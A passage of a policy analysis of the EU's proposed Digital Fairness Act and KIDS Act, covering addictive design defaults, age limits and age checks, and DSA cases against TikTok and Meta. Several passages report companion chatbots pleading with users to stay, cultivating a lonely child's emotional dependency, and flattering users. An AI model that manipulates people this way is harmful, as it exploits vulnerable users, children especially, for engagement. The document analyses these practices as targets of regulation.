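A hypothetical example shows how much the default could matter. Suppose a video app has 100 million adult users in the EU. If 5% of them turn autoplay off under Article 17, 95 million still have it. If autoplay is off by default and 30% turn it on, 30 million have it. The default would then determine whether the 65 million people who never change the setting have autoplay.

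Suppose also that autoplay adds 20 minutes a day to each person's viewing. The off switch would then cut viewing by about 1.7 million hours a day. Turning autoplay off by default would cut it by about 23 million hours, or fourteen times as much.

Fewer hours of viewing are a benefit only if people didn't want those hours. If 39 million of the 65 million would, on reflection, rather not have autoplay and the other 26 million would rather have it, the off switch leaves the 39 million watching 20 minutes a day more than they would like. Off by default leaves the 26 million pressing a button between episodes until they find the setting. Twenty unwanted minutes seem worse than a few button presses, so off by default is much better in this case. It might still be better if the group sizes were reversed, although mildly annoying 39 million people would be a real drawback.

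Allcott and colleagues found that a minority of users lose far more time to autoplay than the rest, but the analysis so far treats all users alike. If that minority are especially likely to use an off switch because they know they have a problem, the switch will do more good than one would expect from the 5% figure. But they may also be the quickest to turn autoplay back on if it is off by default. Only a ban would certainly reach them.

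### What users would lose

The KIDS Act would prohibit addictive features for children but not for adults. Asked why, Virkkunen conceded that addictive design can harm adults too, but said many adults like such features, for example streaks for exercise or language learning. The Commission wanted to let adults choose.

The evidence on autoplay partly supports her, since about half of the participants in the Netflix experiment wanted it back. Grady of ITIF objects more broadly that the Commission "conflates addiction with attention and engagement". If he is right about many of these features, turning them off by default would protect a few people from harm, but everyone who didn't bother to opt in would lose something enjoyable.

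Turning features off by default also disadvantages people who are new to a service. Netflix viewers who lose autoplay know what they are missing, but someone who first opens a language app with streaks disabled may give up in the second week without learning that a streak might have kept them going. The app could explain streaks and ask whether to turn them on, but that would interrupt the lesson.

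These examples suggest that a single default for everything in Article 17 would be crude. Notifications unrelated to a user's activity are a good candidate for off by default, because people who never receive them lose very little, but streaks in a language app are a poor candidate. In a companion chatbot, a default would make hardly any difference, since people who install the app for a relationship would turn the features on right away. Parliament and the Council could set the default for each feature separately, which seems better than either the Commission's rule or Barley's, but it would also let companies lobby 27 governments over each feature.

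A ban makes sense for designs that almost nobody would choose in advance, since it would take away nothing that people value. The companion chatbots' pleas to stay come close, because they kept people talking without making the conversation more enjoyable. The DSA Observatory's call to blacklist some unacceptable addictive practices would be reasonable if legislators kept the list to such cases. Bans are also easy to enforce, because an inspector only has to check that the feature is gone. But a ban on endless scrolling would be hard to justify, because a person who is ill in bed and likes an endless feed would lose it for the sake of people who could have turned it off.

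### The cookie-banner comparison

Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the DFA for the Greens in the European Parliament, expects the off switch to become another "stupid cookie banner". According to Ströbele Romero, she told the Parliament's consumer committee on 9 November that users would have to choose which addictive features to accept or reject whenever they visited a website or app. She also said that technology companies had asked for this opt-out approach, and warned of a "historic mistake".

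Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of what happened with cookie consent. Companies made the consent process hard to navigate, and people's frustration with it became an argument against EU privacy law. If addictive features bring another set of confusing controls, she expects industry to blame Brussels and someone to suggest weakening the rules in the name of simplification.

Her prediction about the politics is plausible, but the comparison with cookie banners doesn't fit an off switch well, because the banners come from a rule that resembles off by default. EU law generally forbids websites to place tracking cookies until the visitor agrees, so websites have a strong reason to ask everyone on arrival. With an off switch, a company has no such reason, because autoplay is already running and the company would rather users didn't think about it. Van Sparrentak's banner would appear only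 if companies took "very visible" to mean a question on arrival. Some might, since they could blame the annoyance on the law, but many would surely prefer an unobtrusive button.

An off-by-default rule would bring consent banners back unless legislators also regulated how companies may ask users to turn features on. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens and colleagues, 2020) examined widely used consent pop-ups on popular British websites and found that only about 12% met minimum legal requirements. In a small experiment, removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

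The DFA would give authorities better tools against this than they had when cookie banners spread. Its blacklist covers making refusal deliberately complicated and repeatedly pressing people to reverse a decision. If addictive features were off by default, an app could therefore ask once whether to turn them on, with equally clear buttons, and would have to accept the answer. If authorities enforced those bans, users would see one extra screen per app. But authorities have often failed to enforce the cookie rules, and an off-by-default rule would depend on better enforcement.

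Automatic signals from browsers and phones could avoid most of the questions. *Getting Digital Fairness Right* (2026), by the American digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), recommends that the DFA support such signals for refusing tracking, and that the law treat banners that override them as unfair. The same idea would work for autoplay and endless scrolling. Phones and browsers already let people who get dizzy from animations ask for less movement, and websites can read that preference. A similar setting for addictive features would reduce a person's sixty decisions to one.

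A single phone setting that covered every app would help whether addictive features were on or off by default, and it would make the default less important. Such a switch would be worth finding even for people who would never go through a dozen menus. The main drawback is that Apple and Google would write the question users see, which would give them more influence over other companies' apps. France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million in March 2025 over how it had implemented its tracking prompt, which suggests that regulators would have to supervise the phone makers too.

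### An off switch as a defence

The wording of Article 10 that the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog quotes does not excuse a manipulative feature just because people can turn it off, so the switch does not give companies the formal defence that Domínguez de Olazábal fears. The switch is more likely to help a company indirectly, as evidence.

Suppose an app learns when each viewer is most tired and shortens the countdown between videos then. An authority challenges this as manipulation and has to show that it is likely to distort viewers' behaviour. The company replies that viewers know about a large button that turns autoplay off permanently, and that those who leave autoplay on have chosen to keep it. A judge may find this persuasive, although evidence on defaults suggests that people often leave a setting alone without making a decision about it.

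Turning autoplay off by default would strengthen this defence, because the company could then say that the viewer had expressly asked for autoplay. That is much better evidence of a choice than a setting the viewer never changed. But agreeing to autoplay doesn't mean agreeing to a countdown that adapts to the viewer's fatigue, so the clarification that Domínguez de Olazábal wants in the law should cover opt-ins as well as off switches. The risk that companies will use this defence is no reason to prefer one remedy to the other.

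### Benefits and costs in euros

The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the package would bring benefits of €13.7 billion a year, about twenty times the continuing costs to business of €678 million. The financial benefits alone, just under €9 billion, would be about thirteen times those costs, so the case for the package as a whole doesn't depend on putting a price on people's time.

That financial figure looks optimistic next to an earlier one. The Commission's 2024 review of consumer law found problems that caused at least €7.9 billion a year in financial harm, excluding lost time and harm to well-being, according to *European Commission consults on the Digital Fairness Act*, a note by the law firm RPC. By the new estimate, the rules would prevent about as much financial harm each year as the review found. If the two figures are comparable, the Commission is assuming that the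 rules will eliminate almost all of that harm. But the earlier figure was a minimum, and the two may not cover the same practices or years.

These totals cover the whole act, but the time component gives some indication of how much the off switch might have contributed. The roughly €5 billion a year left for time comes to about €11 for each of the EU's 450 million residents. Leisure has no market price, so economists usually value it at a fraction of the average wage. At €10 an hour, €11 corresponds to an hour and six minutes per person per year.

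Allcott and colleagues estimated unwanted social media use at 48 minutes a day. If the Commission had expected the off switch to prevent even a tenth of that, the time saved would be worth many times €5 billion. So it either expected the switch to save very little time or was mainly counting something else. Studies of consumer harm usually define lost time as the hours people spend sorting out a problem, such as cancelling a subscription they never wanted. That definition would exclude an evening lost to autoplay.

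## Stricter rules for children

An off switch helps people who notice that a feature takes up too much of their time and then turn it off. The Commission is willing to rely on adults to do that, but it proposed firmer limits for under-18s in the KIDS Act, COM(2026) 681, published on 17 September 2026, eight weeks before the DFA.

Children are usually treated differently from adults because they have less self-control and less experience of managing without it. 5Rights Foundation's *AI systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of children are now illegal* reports that the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act already recognise that some risks may be acceptable for adults but not for children. Although self-control doesn't suddenly improve at 18, it explains the stricter rules for children better than the reason von der Leyen gave in May. She blamed business models that "treat our children's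 attention as a commodity", according to Malay Mail (2026), but the same companies sell adults' attention too.

Most respondents to the Commission's DFA consultation who wanted action on addictive design favoured turning such features off by default for both minors and adults. The Commission chose a stricter rule for minors, prohibiting the features, and a more lenient one for adults, who would get an off switch.

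### Accounts at 13 and 15

Article 6 of the KIDS Act would bar social networks and video-sharing platforms from giving an account to anyone under 15, as the media lawyer Stephan Dreyer explains in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*. The ban covers services with at least one risky characteristic, such as public livestreaming, contact with strangers, recommendations based on profiling, or incentives for heavy use. Every large platform has at least one of these, and small services are not exempt.

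Parents can make an exception for a child of 13 or 14 by setting up a "mini account". They approve new contacts in advance and can limit how many the child has. The service must also cut off the child's access after an hour a day. Parents can shorten the hour but not extend it, which fits badly with von der Leyen's promise to "put parents back in the driving seat". According to Dreyer, the limit applies to each service separately, so a child with mini accounts on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube could spend three hours a day on them.

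Children under 13 could not have a social media account. From the age of three, they could use video platforms designed for young children through a parent's account, for up to an hour a day and without search or recommendations.

Teenagers could open their own accounts from age 15. In Germany, they would still need a parent's consent to have their data processed until they turn 16, because EU privacy law sets that age by default and Germany hasn't lowered it.

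The age limit was in dispute until just before publication. Three days earlier, Stanciuc (2026), in *The Commission unveils its EU Kids Act on Thursday*, reported that the Commission's expert panel favoured 13 and France favoured 15. The proposal uses both. LaCasse, in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*, calls the age restrictions "bracketed", which probably means that the rules differ by age bracket. It could also mean that the ages are provisional, since EU negotiators put unsettled wording in square brackets, but none of the ages seems to be marked that way. Dreyer cites 15 as the figure in Article 6(1), and the European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* gives the same figure without qualification.

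Several countries have adopted or proposed their own age limits for social media. Australia has barred under-16s from having accounts since December 2025. The British government has announced a ban for under-16s, and France's National Assembly voted in January 2026 for a limit of 15. *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* (Smalley, 2026) also lists Spain, China and Turkey among the countries that have adopted or plan such bans. The Commission wants one age throughout the EU, so a member state that preferred 16 would probably have to accept 15.

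### Addictive design for minors

Article 9 would forbid companies to design or run social media and video-sharing platforms in ways intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, lists the designs it names:

- autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks
- notifications meant to pull minors back to the service
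- rewards for posting or livestreaming
- mechanisms that pressure users to return regularly or lose a benefit, which describes streaks.

Article 9 names only feeds without meaningful breaks, so a feed for under-18s that stopped every ten minutes and waited for the user might comply. Companies will surely test how short a break can be. Press summaries simplify the rule; *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s* (Stanciuc, 2026), for example, describes it as "no infinite scroll" for under-18s.

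Article 17 of the DFA also depends on compulsive or excessive use, but an authority has to show that the company designed the feature to have this effect or could reasonably have foreseen it. Under the KIDS Act, the effect only has to be likely, even if the company had no way of knowing. This difference will rarely matter in practice, because a company that records every tap can foresee most likely effects. The more important difference is that Article 9 of the KIDS Act refers to use *by minors*, so a platform couldn't defend a feature by showing that adults cope with it well.

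The rules differ far more in their consequences than in their definitions. The DFA allows autoplay to stay on until the user disables it, while Article 9 would prohibit uninterrupted autoplay for a 16-year-old, even with a parent's permission.

But Article 9 applies to far fewer services. Netflix and Duolingo are neither social networks nor video-sharing platforms, so a 12-year-old would apparently get only the protection an adult gets from Netflix's autoplay or a Duolingo streak, which is a switch. That seems about right for Duolingo but is harder to defend for Netflix, because the most direct experimental evidence that any of these features lengthens use concerns Netflix's autoplay.

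Much of Article 9 turns existing advice into law. The DSA already requires online platforms open to minors, except those run by the smallest companies, to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on how to do so. They recommend private accounts by default, and changes to recommender systems so that children don't get stuck in "rabbit holes" of similar content, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission issues DSA guidance on protecting children online* (2025). Galissaire notes that they also recommend turning off by default any features that can contribute to excessive use. The guidelines include safeguards for AI features because the Commission thought that chatbots and companions built into platforms might create new risks for minors.

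These guidelines are not binding, but Article 9 would be, and it would replace a default with a prohibition. The European Commission (2026) planned to evaluate the guidelines during 2026, so it may have proposed Article 9 before it knew how well the guidelines worked.

### Chatbots for minors

Press accounts of the chatbot rules contradict one another. TechSpot's *The European Union wants to ban chatbots and online games for kids*, based on a Reuters report about a draft, described a ban for under-15s. Stanciuc wrote that the proposal switches off AI companions for minors by default. At the presentation, Virkkunen said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

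Article 14 of the proposal restricts the design of AI companions and of general chatbots that minors can use, Roeingh explains. Providers must avoid features and behaviour that simulate interpersonal relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependencies. The article doesn't ban companions, and the age limit of 15 for accounts applies only to social networks and video-sharing platforms. The idea that chatbots must be "off by default" probably comes from a separate rule on chatbots inside social networks, video platforms and games. Those services may not activate a chatbot automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it, and they must make opting out easy. A chatbot that a child opens in its own app doesn't have to start switched off.

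Virkkunen's phrase conveys the aim but goes further than the text. A chatbot could still have a name and a kind manner, and it could comfort a 15-year-old after a row with a friend, but it could not tell the teenager that nobody else understands them.

Most cases will be less obvious, because dependence builds up slowly. Roeingh imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them and promises always to be there. No single message looks harmful, but after months of them the child may rely on the companion more than on other people. Providers would have to assess this risk before release, without evidence from children who have used the product for months. Experiments on companion chatbots so far have mostly involved adults.

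Providers would also have to monitor the risk after release, but micro and small enterprises would be exempt. That exemption is hard to justify, because a firm with fewer than 50 employees could run a companion app that reaches a great many children.

An inspector could check the rule on memory more easily. By default, a chatbot may not reuse what a minor said in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. If a child mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday, the chatbot may still take them into account on Tuesday. But nobody knows in advance which remarks will matter, so a company that wants to use the exception will have to screen every conversation and keep a record of the most sensitive parts. Another drawback, which Balint's bill in the United States shares, is that a homework assistant would forget what a pupil finds difficult.

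Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) welcomes a single framework for companions and general chatbots but asks for clearly defined duties and independent verification. Verification looks feasible, since a tester could simulate several months of conversations between a chatbot and a lonely teenager and check whether the chatbot uses guilt, expresses jealousy or discourages the teenager from seeing friends. Listing such behaviour in the law would also give providers a much clearer standard than "emotional dependencies".

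Some companies may find it easier to exclude minors. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Parliament may also want an age limit. A committee report described in the European Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors* called for a minimum age of 16 for social media and AI companions, unless parents consent.

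### One app at 14 and at 30

Suppose a 14-year-old girl and her 30-year-old uncle both use a large short-video app with a built-in chatbot. If both proposals became law unchanged, the app would have to treat the two users roughly as follows.

| | The niece, 14 | The uncle, 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Mini account under a parent's control | His own |
| Daily limit | One hour | None |
| Autoplay and endless scrolling | Only with meaningful breaks | On, with an off switch |
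| Streaks | None | On, with an off switch |
| Recommendations | No feed based on tracking | Personalised, with the DSA's alternative without profiling |
| Chatbot | Inactive at first, without memory by default or a relationship likely to create dependency | May simulate a relationship, with an off switch |

According to Galissaire, the KIDS Act's design duties apply by default to every user, unless the provider has found through an age check that the person is over 18. If an adult refuses the check, the app must give them the same protections as a minor.

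On social media and video platforms, adults would therefore not get uninterrupted autoplay until they passed an age check. This is close to the off-by-default rule that the Commission rejected for adults in the DFA. The off switch would matter on these platforms only for people who had passed the check. If many adults refused the check, the KIDS Act might reduce their scrolling more than the DFA would. On Netflix and in language apps, the DFA would work as the Commission describes.

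The niece can open her own account at 15 and loses the one-hour limit, but the design rules protect her until she is 18. At that point autoplay, streaks and a personalised feed can all start at once, though she has never had to manage them. Legislators could soften this change by keeping the features off until new adults turn them on.

### Age checks and privacy

A service can't find out which users are children without checking adults too. More than four in five EU residents are adults, so most people who have to prove their age will be adults, whom the KIDS Act isn't meant to protect.

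Better Internet for Kids, an EU information service, uses "age assurance" for any method of establishing age. Age estimation means guessing someone's age from a face scan, typing style or interests. Age verification relies on official documents or a trusted digital identity and is more accurate. Estimation is poorly suited to a limit of 15, because a scan that is wrong by a year or two can't separate a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old. Guessing age from interests also requires a platform to profile its users, including the children whose profiling the law would restrict.

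Platforms would have six months after the rules start to apply to establish whether existing account holders are at least 15. They would then have to deactivate accounts whose owner's age they couldn't determine. Dreyer explains that platforms could skip the check if they were already highly certain that a user was old enough, for example because the account had existed for many years or the user had registered a credit card.

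The Commission released a prototype age-verification app together with the July 2025 guidelines. A user proves their age to the app once, for instance with an ID card, and the app sends websites only confirmation that the user is old enough. In principle, websites don't receive the user's name, and whoever confirmed the age can't see which websites the user visits. This protects privacy better than sending a passport photo to every platform. In October 2025, for example, the chat service Discord said that attackers might have obtained identity documents belonging to about 70,000 users, which a contractor had held for age-related appeals.

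Even with a good age-verification app, people without a suitable phone or document may lose access, and a system built to confirm age could later be used to confirm other things. Writing for the EFF, Schmon (2026) warns in *EU Kids Act Won't Keep the Internet Accountable and Trustworthy* that the law would put services behind age gates and weaken everybody's privacy. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, considers the planned checks neither necessary nor mature, according to Meineck (2026) in *EU-Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor Alterskontrollen*. His opinion doesn't bind the Commission, but EU courts also consider whether a restriction on privacy is necessary.

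The technology industry agrees with the privacy campaigners here. *EU Online Age Checks Make Privacy Trade-Offs Unavoidable, CCIA Europe Warns* (Peters, 2026) presents the objection of the trade association CCIA Europe. Its members would have to run the checks and would lose young users, which is a reason to discount the objection. That reason doesn't apply to the German child-protection association Kinderschutzbund or the parents' groups whose criticism appears in *So breit ist die Kritik an Alterskontrollen im EU Kids Act* (Meineck, 2026).

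For mini accounts, the platform must also verify that the adult is the child's guardian. An identity card shows a person's age but not whose parent they are, and separated parents may disagree. Ströbele Romero reports in *EU-Länder haben Bedenken zum Kids Act* (2026) that Germany is among the governments with doubts about proof of custody.

### Children's rights

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children a right to protection, but also rights to information, expression, association and privacy. Critics say that age limits protect children at the expense of their other rights. In a 2024 survey that the Council of the EU cites, people aged 16 to 18 named social media as their main source of news about politics and society. The KIDS Act would let people of that age have their own accounts, so the survey is a weaker objection to it than it appears. Younger children could still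 watch videos on platforms that don't require an account, and non-profit encyclopedias are exempt.

The limits on expression are a bigger problem. A 14-year-old who wants to campaign against the closure of her school could read about it but couldn't post without a parent's agreement. The rule would be hardest on teenagers who can't confide in their parents, such as a gay 14-year-old in a hostile family, whose parents would have to set up the account and approve every contact. Messaging services fall outside the proposal, but they help only someone who already knows whom to write to. Dreyer also points out that much of the risk from unwanted contact arises on those services, so the exemption leaves a gap in protection.

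The age limits and the design rules are in some tension. If the design rules work, a 14-year-old's account will have no uninterrupted autoplay, messages from strangers or feed based on tracking, so there will be less reason to keep her off social media. Supporters of the age limits can reply that design rules take years to enforce, and that parents find it hard to refuse one child an account when the whole class has one. A common age limit solves the second problem even if some children evade it. *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that the Commission's expert panel also wanted a cultural change in how families manage social media.

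The first substantial evidence comes from Australia, where the online safety regulator published an evaluation covering more than 4,100 children and families in July 2026. Dunkel (2026) cites it in *The Privacy We're Trading for a Child-Safety Fairy Tale* to argue that age limits don't deliver the protection governments promise. But seven months is hardly enough time to find out whether children are better off, though it is enough to find out whether they have lost their accounts.

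European governments don't agree on the limits either. Estonia rejects them, and several other member states criticise the mini accounts, Ströbele Romero reports. Parliament, by contrast, adopted its resolution for a minimum age of 16 by 483 votes to 82, with 86 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Protection of minors online* (2025). Like the Commission, Parliament would let children in from 13 if their parents consented, so on access to social media the two differ mainly over whether 15-year-olds should need permission.

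## Whether existing law already covers these features

Jitse Goutbeek reports for the European Policy Centre that Apple, Google, TikTok and other companies all told the Commission in its 2025 consultation on the DFA that EU law already deals with the harms in question. In more detail, the trade association CCIA Europe's *Upcoming Digital Fairness Act Risks Duplicating Existing EU Rules, New Explainer Warns* (2026) argues that existing laws cover many of the practices the DFA targets. The DSA holds platforms accountable, the UCPD prohibits misleading and aggressive practices, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people rights over their personal data. CCIA accepts that problems remain but blames poor enforcement. It argues that the EU should first enforce the rules it has, because another law would repeat existing duties and add costs without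 solving that problem. CCIA's *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (2026), published on the day of the proposal, lists addictive design among the overlaps.

The rest of the argument depends on the claim that existing law already covers these features. If no existing law covers a feature, better enforcement can't protect users from it, and a new rule wouldn't duplicate an existing one.

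The DFA would repeal the UCPD and take over its contents, so the charge of duplication doesn't apply to that directive either. Any overlap is with laws that would stay in force, mainly the DSA and the GDPR, and with the proposed KIDS Act.

### The DSA's ban on manipulation

Article 25 of the DSA forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The Commission has already enforced it, fining X €120 million in December 2025, partly because anyone could buy a blue checkmark that looked like proof of identity. The checkmark deceived users, which autoplay does not do.

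Article 25 also has a large exception for practices that the UCPD or the GDPR covers. The UCPD covers nearly everything a company does to sell or promote a service to consumers, and the Commission's 2021 guidance treats scrolling through a feed as a decision that the directive protects. On a broad reading of the exception, endless scrolling therefore falls under the UCPD and not Article 25. On a narrow reading, the exception removes only what the UCPD prohibits, and Article 25 can deal with the rest. The DSA Observatory calls the relationship between the two laws unclear and warns that this could undermine enforcement.

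On the broad reading, only one of the two laws protects users against any given manipulative practice, although companies that cite both make it sound as if both apply. A company accused under either law can then argue that the authority should have used the other.

### Systemic risks

Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. At least once a year, these companies must assess the systemic risks of their services, which include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks.

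Neither article mentions addictive design, as Fernandes and Palumbo's observation about the DFA and the KIDS Act implies. But the DSA's preamble links interface design to addiction, so a company would find it hard to argue that the law doesn't cover addictive design.

According to the DSA Observatory, three rounds of assessments show that platforms have largely avoided examining their own interfaces and recommender systems, and have focused instead on "bad actors" who post illegal or forbidden content. The Observatory also objects that the DSA's rules on systemic risk and dark patterns give consumers no concrete rights against a platform. A user can't invoke Article 35 of the DSA to get TikTok without endless scrolling, whereas Article 17 of the DFA would oblige TikTok to offer that option.

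### The TikTok case

The Commission opened its case against TikTok in February 2024 and published preliminary findings on addictive design two years later. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) names endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and the app's highly personalised recommender system. Except for the recommender system, these are the features the DFA would later list.

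The Commission found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm its users and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission also says that a constant supply of new videos puts users' brains into "autopilot mode", which may lead to compulsive behaviour. Experiments support this only indirectly for endless scrolling, but under Article 34 the Commission only has to show that TikTok failed to examine a serious risk properly, which is much easier than proving that scrolling made anybody ill.

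It also found TikTok's countermeasures too weak, because users could easily dismiss the screen-time tools and the parental controls took time and skill to set up. The criticism of parental controls applies to the DFA's off switch too.

The Commission wants TikTok to change the app's basic design. Its suggestions include effective screen-time breaks, including at night, changes to the recommender system, and disabling endless scrolling "over time". "Over time" could mean phasing the feature out permanently or turning it off after someone has scrolled for a while. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, understood the Commission to want endless scrolling removed altogether. Either version would go further than Article 17, because it would also protect adults who never open the settings.

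TikTok called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and promised to challenge them by every available means. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum at about $11 billion. A fine near that limit is unlikely.

This answer is in tension with what TikTok told the Commission in the DFA consultation. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because a company can accept that a law applies to it and still deny breaking it. But if TikTok convinces the courts that the DSA doesn't require it to change endless scrolling, it will also have shown that the DSA doesn't solve the problem.

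The Commission has since extended its case with preliminary findings on the safety of minors in July 2026 (Chen, *EU says TikTok hasn’t done enough to ensure minors' safety*, 2026) and findings about "rabbit holes" on 6 November. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even a series of videos about sadness, isolation or body image. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026), Isola expects consequences for other large platforms with similar feeds.

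The November findings support the industry's argument better than anything else in the case. The DSA already covers recommender systems on the largest platforms, and the DFA would mostly not regulate those systems.

By early December 2026, nearly three years after opening the case, the Commission had apparently not reached a final decision on any of these findings.

### Meta and Snapchat

On 10 July 2026 the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook. Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules* reports that the findings concern features that encourage addictive use, particularly among children and vulnerable adults. NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026) reports that Meta has to change key features or risk a fine that could run into billions of euros.

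Separate findings against Meta, concerning scam advertisements, followed on 3 December. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) sets out a procedure that also applies to the case on addictive design. Meta can examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, while the Commission consults a board of national regulators. The Commission can only then formally decide that Meta broke the law and impose a fine.

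The Commission has made less progress with Snapchat. In October 2025 it asked Snapchat, YouTube, Apple and Google how they protect minors, but it doesn't seem to have published any findings on addictive design at Snapchat.

A case about Snapchat streaks would face a further difficulty. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging service. Friends keep a streak going by sending each other private messages, so the company could argue that its best-known addictive feature is outside the DSA's strictest rules. Under the DFA, it presumably wouldn't matter which part of the app a streak belonged to.

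### Consumer law and data protection

The UCPD applies to every trader, so its legal scope is much wider than the DSA's. But the 2024 Fitness Check had mixed findings on how well it works online. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's summary, the laws reviewed were fit for purpose in principle but were falling behind newer practices, including addictive design.

A general ban on unfair practices can extend to a new design, but nobody can know in advance whether a court will agree that it does. Industry can cite the ban's breadth, while campaigners can cite the uncertainty about how courts will rule.

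A national authority that wants to challenge autoplay on a streaming service under the UCPD must first show that the practice falls short of professional diligence, which the directive defines by reference to honest market practice and good faith. The company will point out that nearly all its rivals use autoplay too. The authority must then show that autoplay materially distorts the average consumer's behaviour, or is likely to. The company holds the viewing data that would settle this, while the best independent evidence is an experiment with 76 Netflix users. Even if the authority proves that people watch for longer, the company can reply that they were well informed.

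Authorities can still use the directive where a design also makes people spend money. In January 2026 the Italian competition authority opened cases against Activision Blizzard over the mobile games *Diablo Immortal* and *Call of Duty: Mobile*. It suspected that the games' design pushed people to play often, play for long sessions and buy things. But these cases rely on Italy's law implementing the UCPD, and a decision in Italy wouldn't bind an authority in Finland.

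The DSA Observatory proposes solving the problem of evidence by reversing the burden of proof, so that companies would have to show that their designs don't exploit users. The DFA doesn't go that far, but under it authorities wouldn't have to prove exploitation when a required off switch is missing.

The GDPR covers even less of Article 17's list. It governs how companies use personal data, so it can restrict a notification that an app times to a user's habits, or a feed that draws on a detailed profile. Autoplay and endless scrolling need no personal data. A streak uses some, since the app has to count the days, but the record is very small, so a privacy complaint about it would be weak.

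CCIA also cites the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, which applies to Netflix. According to CCIA, the directive's rules cover advertising, European content and the protection of minors. None of them requires a service to let adults turn off autoplay.

### What falls between the laws

Whether the DSA covers these features depends largely on how it classifies the service. The table shows how its rules apply to several kinds of service. It omits the exception for consumer and data protection law, which limits Article 25 in every case.

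| Service | Ban on manipulative interfaces (Article 25) | Duty to reduce systemic risks (Articles 34 and 35) |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok, Instagram | Yes | Yes |
| Video platform with 5 million EU users | Yes, unless a small firm runs it | No |
| Roblox | Yes | By January 2027 |
| Single-player mobile game | No | No |
| Netflix | No | No |
| ChatGPT | Probably not | Search by January 2027, chat uncertain |
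| Replika | No | No |

A platform with 5 million users can copy every feature for which the Commission is pursuing TikTok without having to assess the effects. Exempting smaller platforms is reasonable because a risk assessment is expensive and a design affects more people on a huge platform. But the same feature affects a particular user equally on either app, and adding a switch for autoplay costs far less than an annual assessment.

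Only some games count as platforms under the Digital Services Act. Roblox does because it hosts games that its users make. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced on 31 August 2026 that Roblox would have to meet the Act's stricter duties. A puzzle game that a studio makes itself isn't a platform, even if many people play it and build up long streaks.

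Hutmacher, Naderer and colleagues (2026) also see relevant gaps that the DFA could close, in a collection of statements by researchers titled *Geplante EU-Regeln für gerechte digitale Märkte*. For streaming services, most games and companion apps, the industry's claim that existing law already covers these features therefore depends on the UCPD's demanding general test.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

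On 31 August ChatGPT also became the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA (Stanciuc, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, 2026). The Commission classed it as a very large online search engine. Its search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold.

Most people don't use ChatGPT mainly as a search engine, though, and someone who writes to it about a divorce isn't searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the Commission regards ChatGPT as a "hybrid service", and that it is still undecided whether the chat function will ever be designated separately. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" of the search engine, which would require OpenAI to assess the chat function's risks too.

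If that argument succeeds, OpenAI will have to examine whether a warm persona or constant flattery damages users' mental well-being, and reduce the risk if it does. But OpenAI will propose the measures itself, and users won't be able to demand an off switch. Article 25 won't apply, because it binds only online platforms, and a search engine isn't one.

The designation may help more through two other duties. OpenAI announced in the summer that advertisers would be able to place ads in ChatGPT across Europe. It will have to include its advertising system in its risk assessment and publish a record of the ads. Approved outside researchers will also be able to request data on systemic risks. Research on emotional attachment to general assistants has so far depended heavily on what companies chose to share, such as Anthropic's data on users' conversations with Claude. It is uncertain how much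 data researchers will get, because these chats are so private.

None of this applies to a dedicated companion app. Character.AI's public library may count as an online platform because users can publish characters there for others to talk to, but the conversations in which a character pleads with someone to stay are private. The AI Act's ban on manipulation would rarely help either, because its threshold of harm is high.

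### Whether enforcement is the real problem

CCIA is right that authorities have enforced the existing rules slowly. Goutbeek agrees, but he sees this as a reason to change the law rather than leave it alone. Writing for the European Policy Centre, he argues that enforcement is slow because the laws require authorities to prove, case by case, that manipulation was "material" or harm "significant", and companies add new features in the meantime. He therefore wants clear prohibitions.

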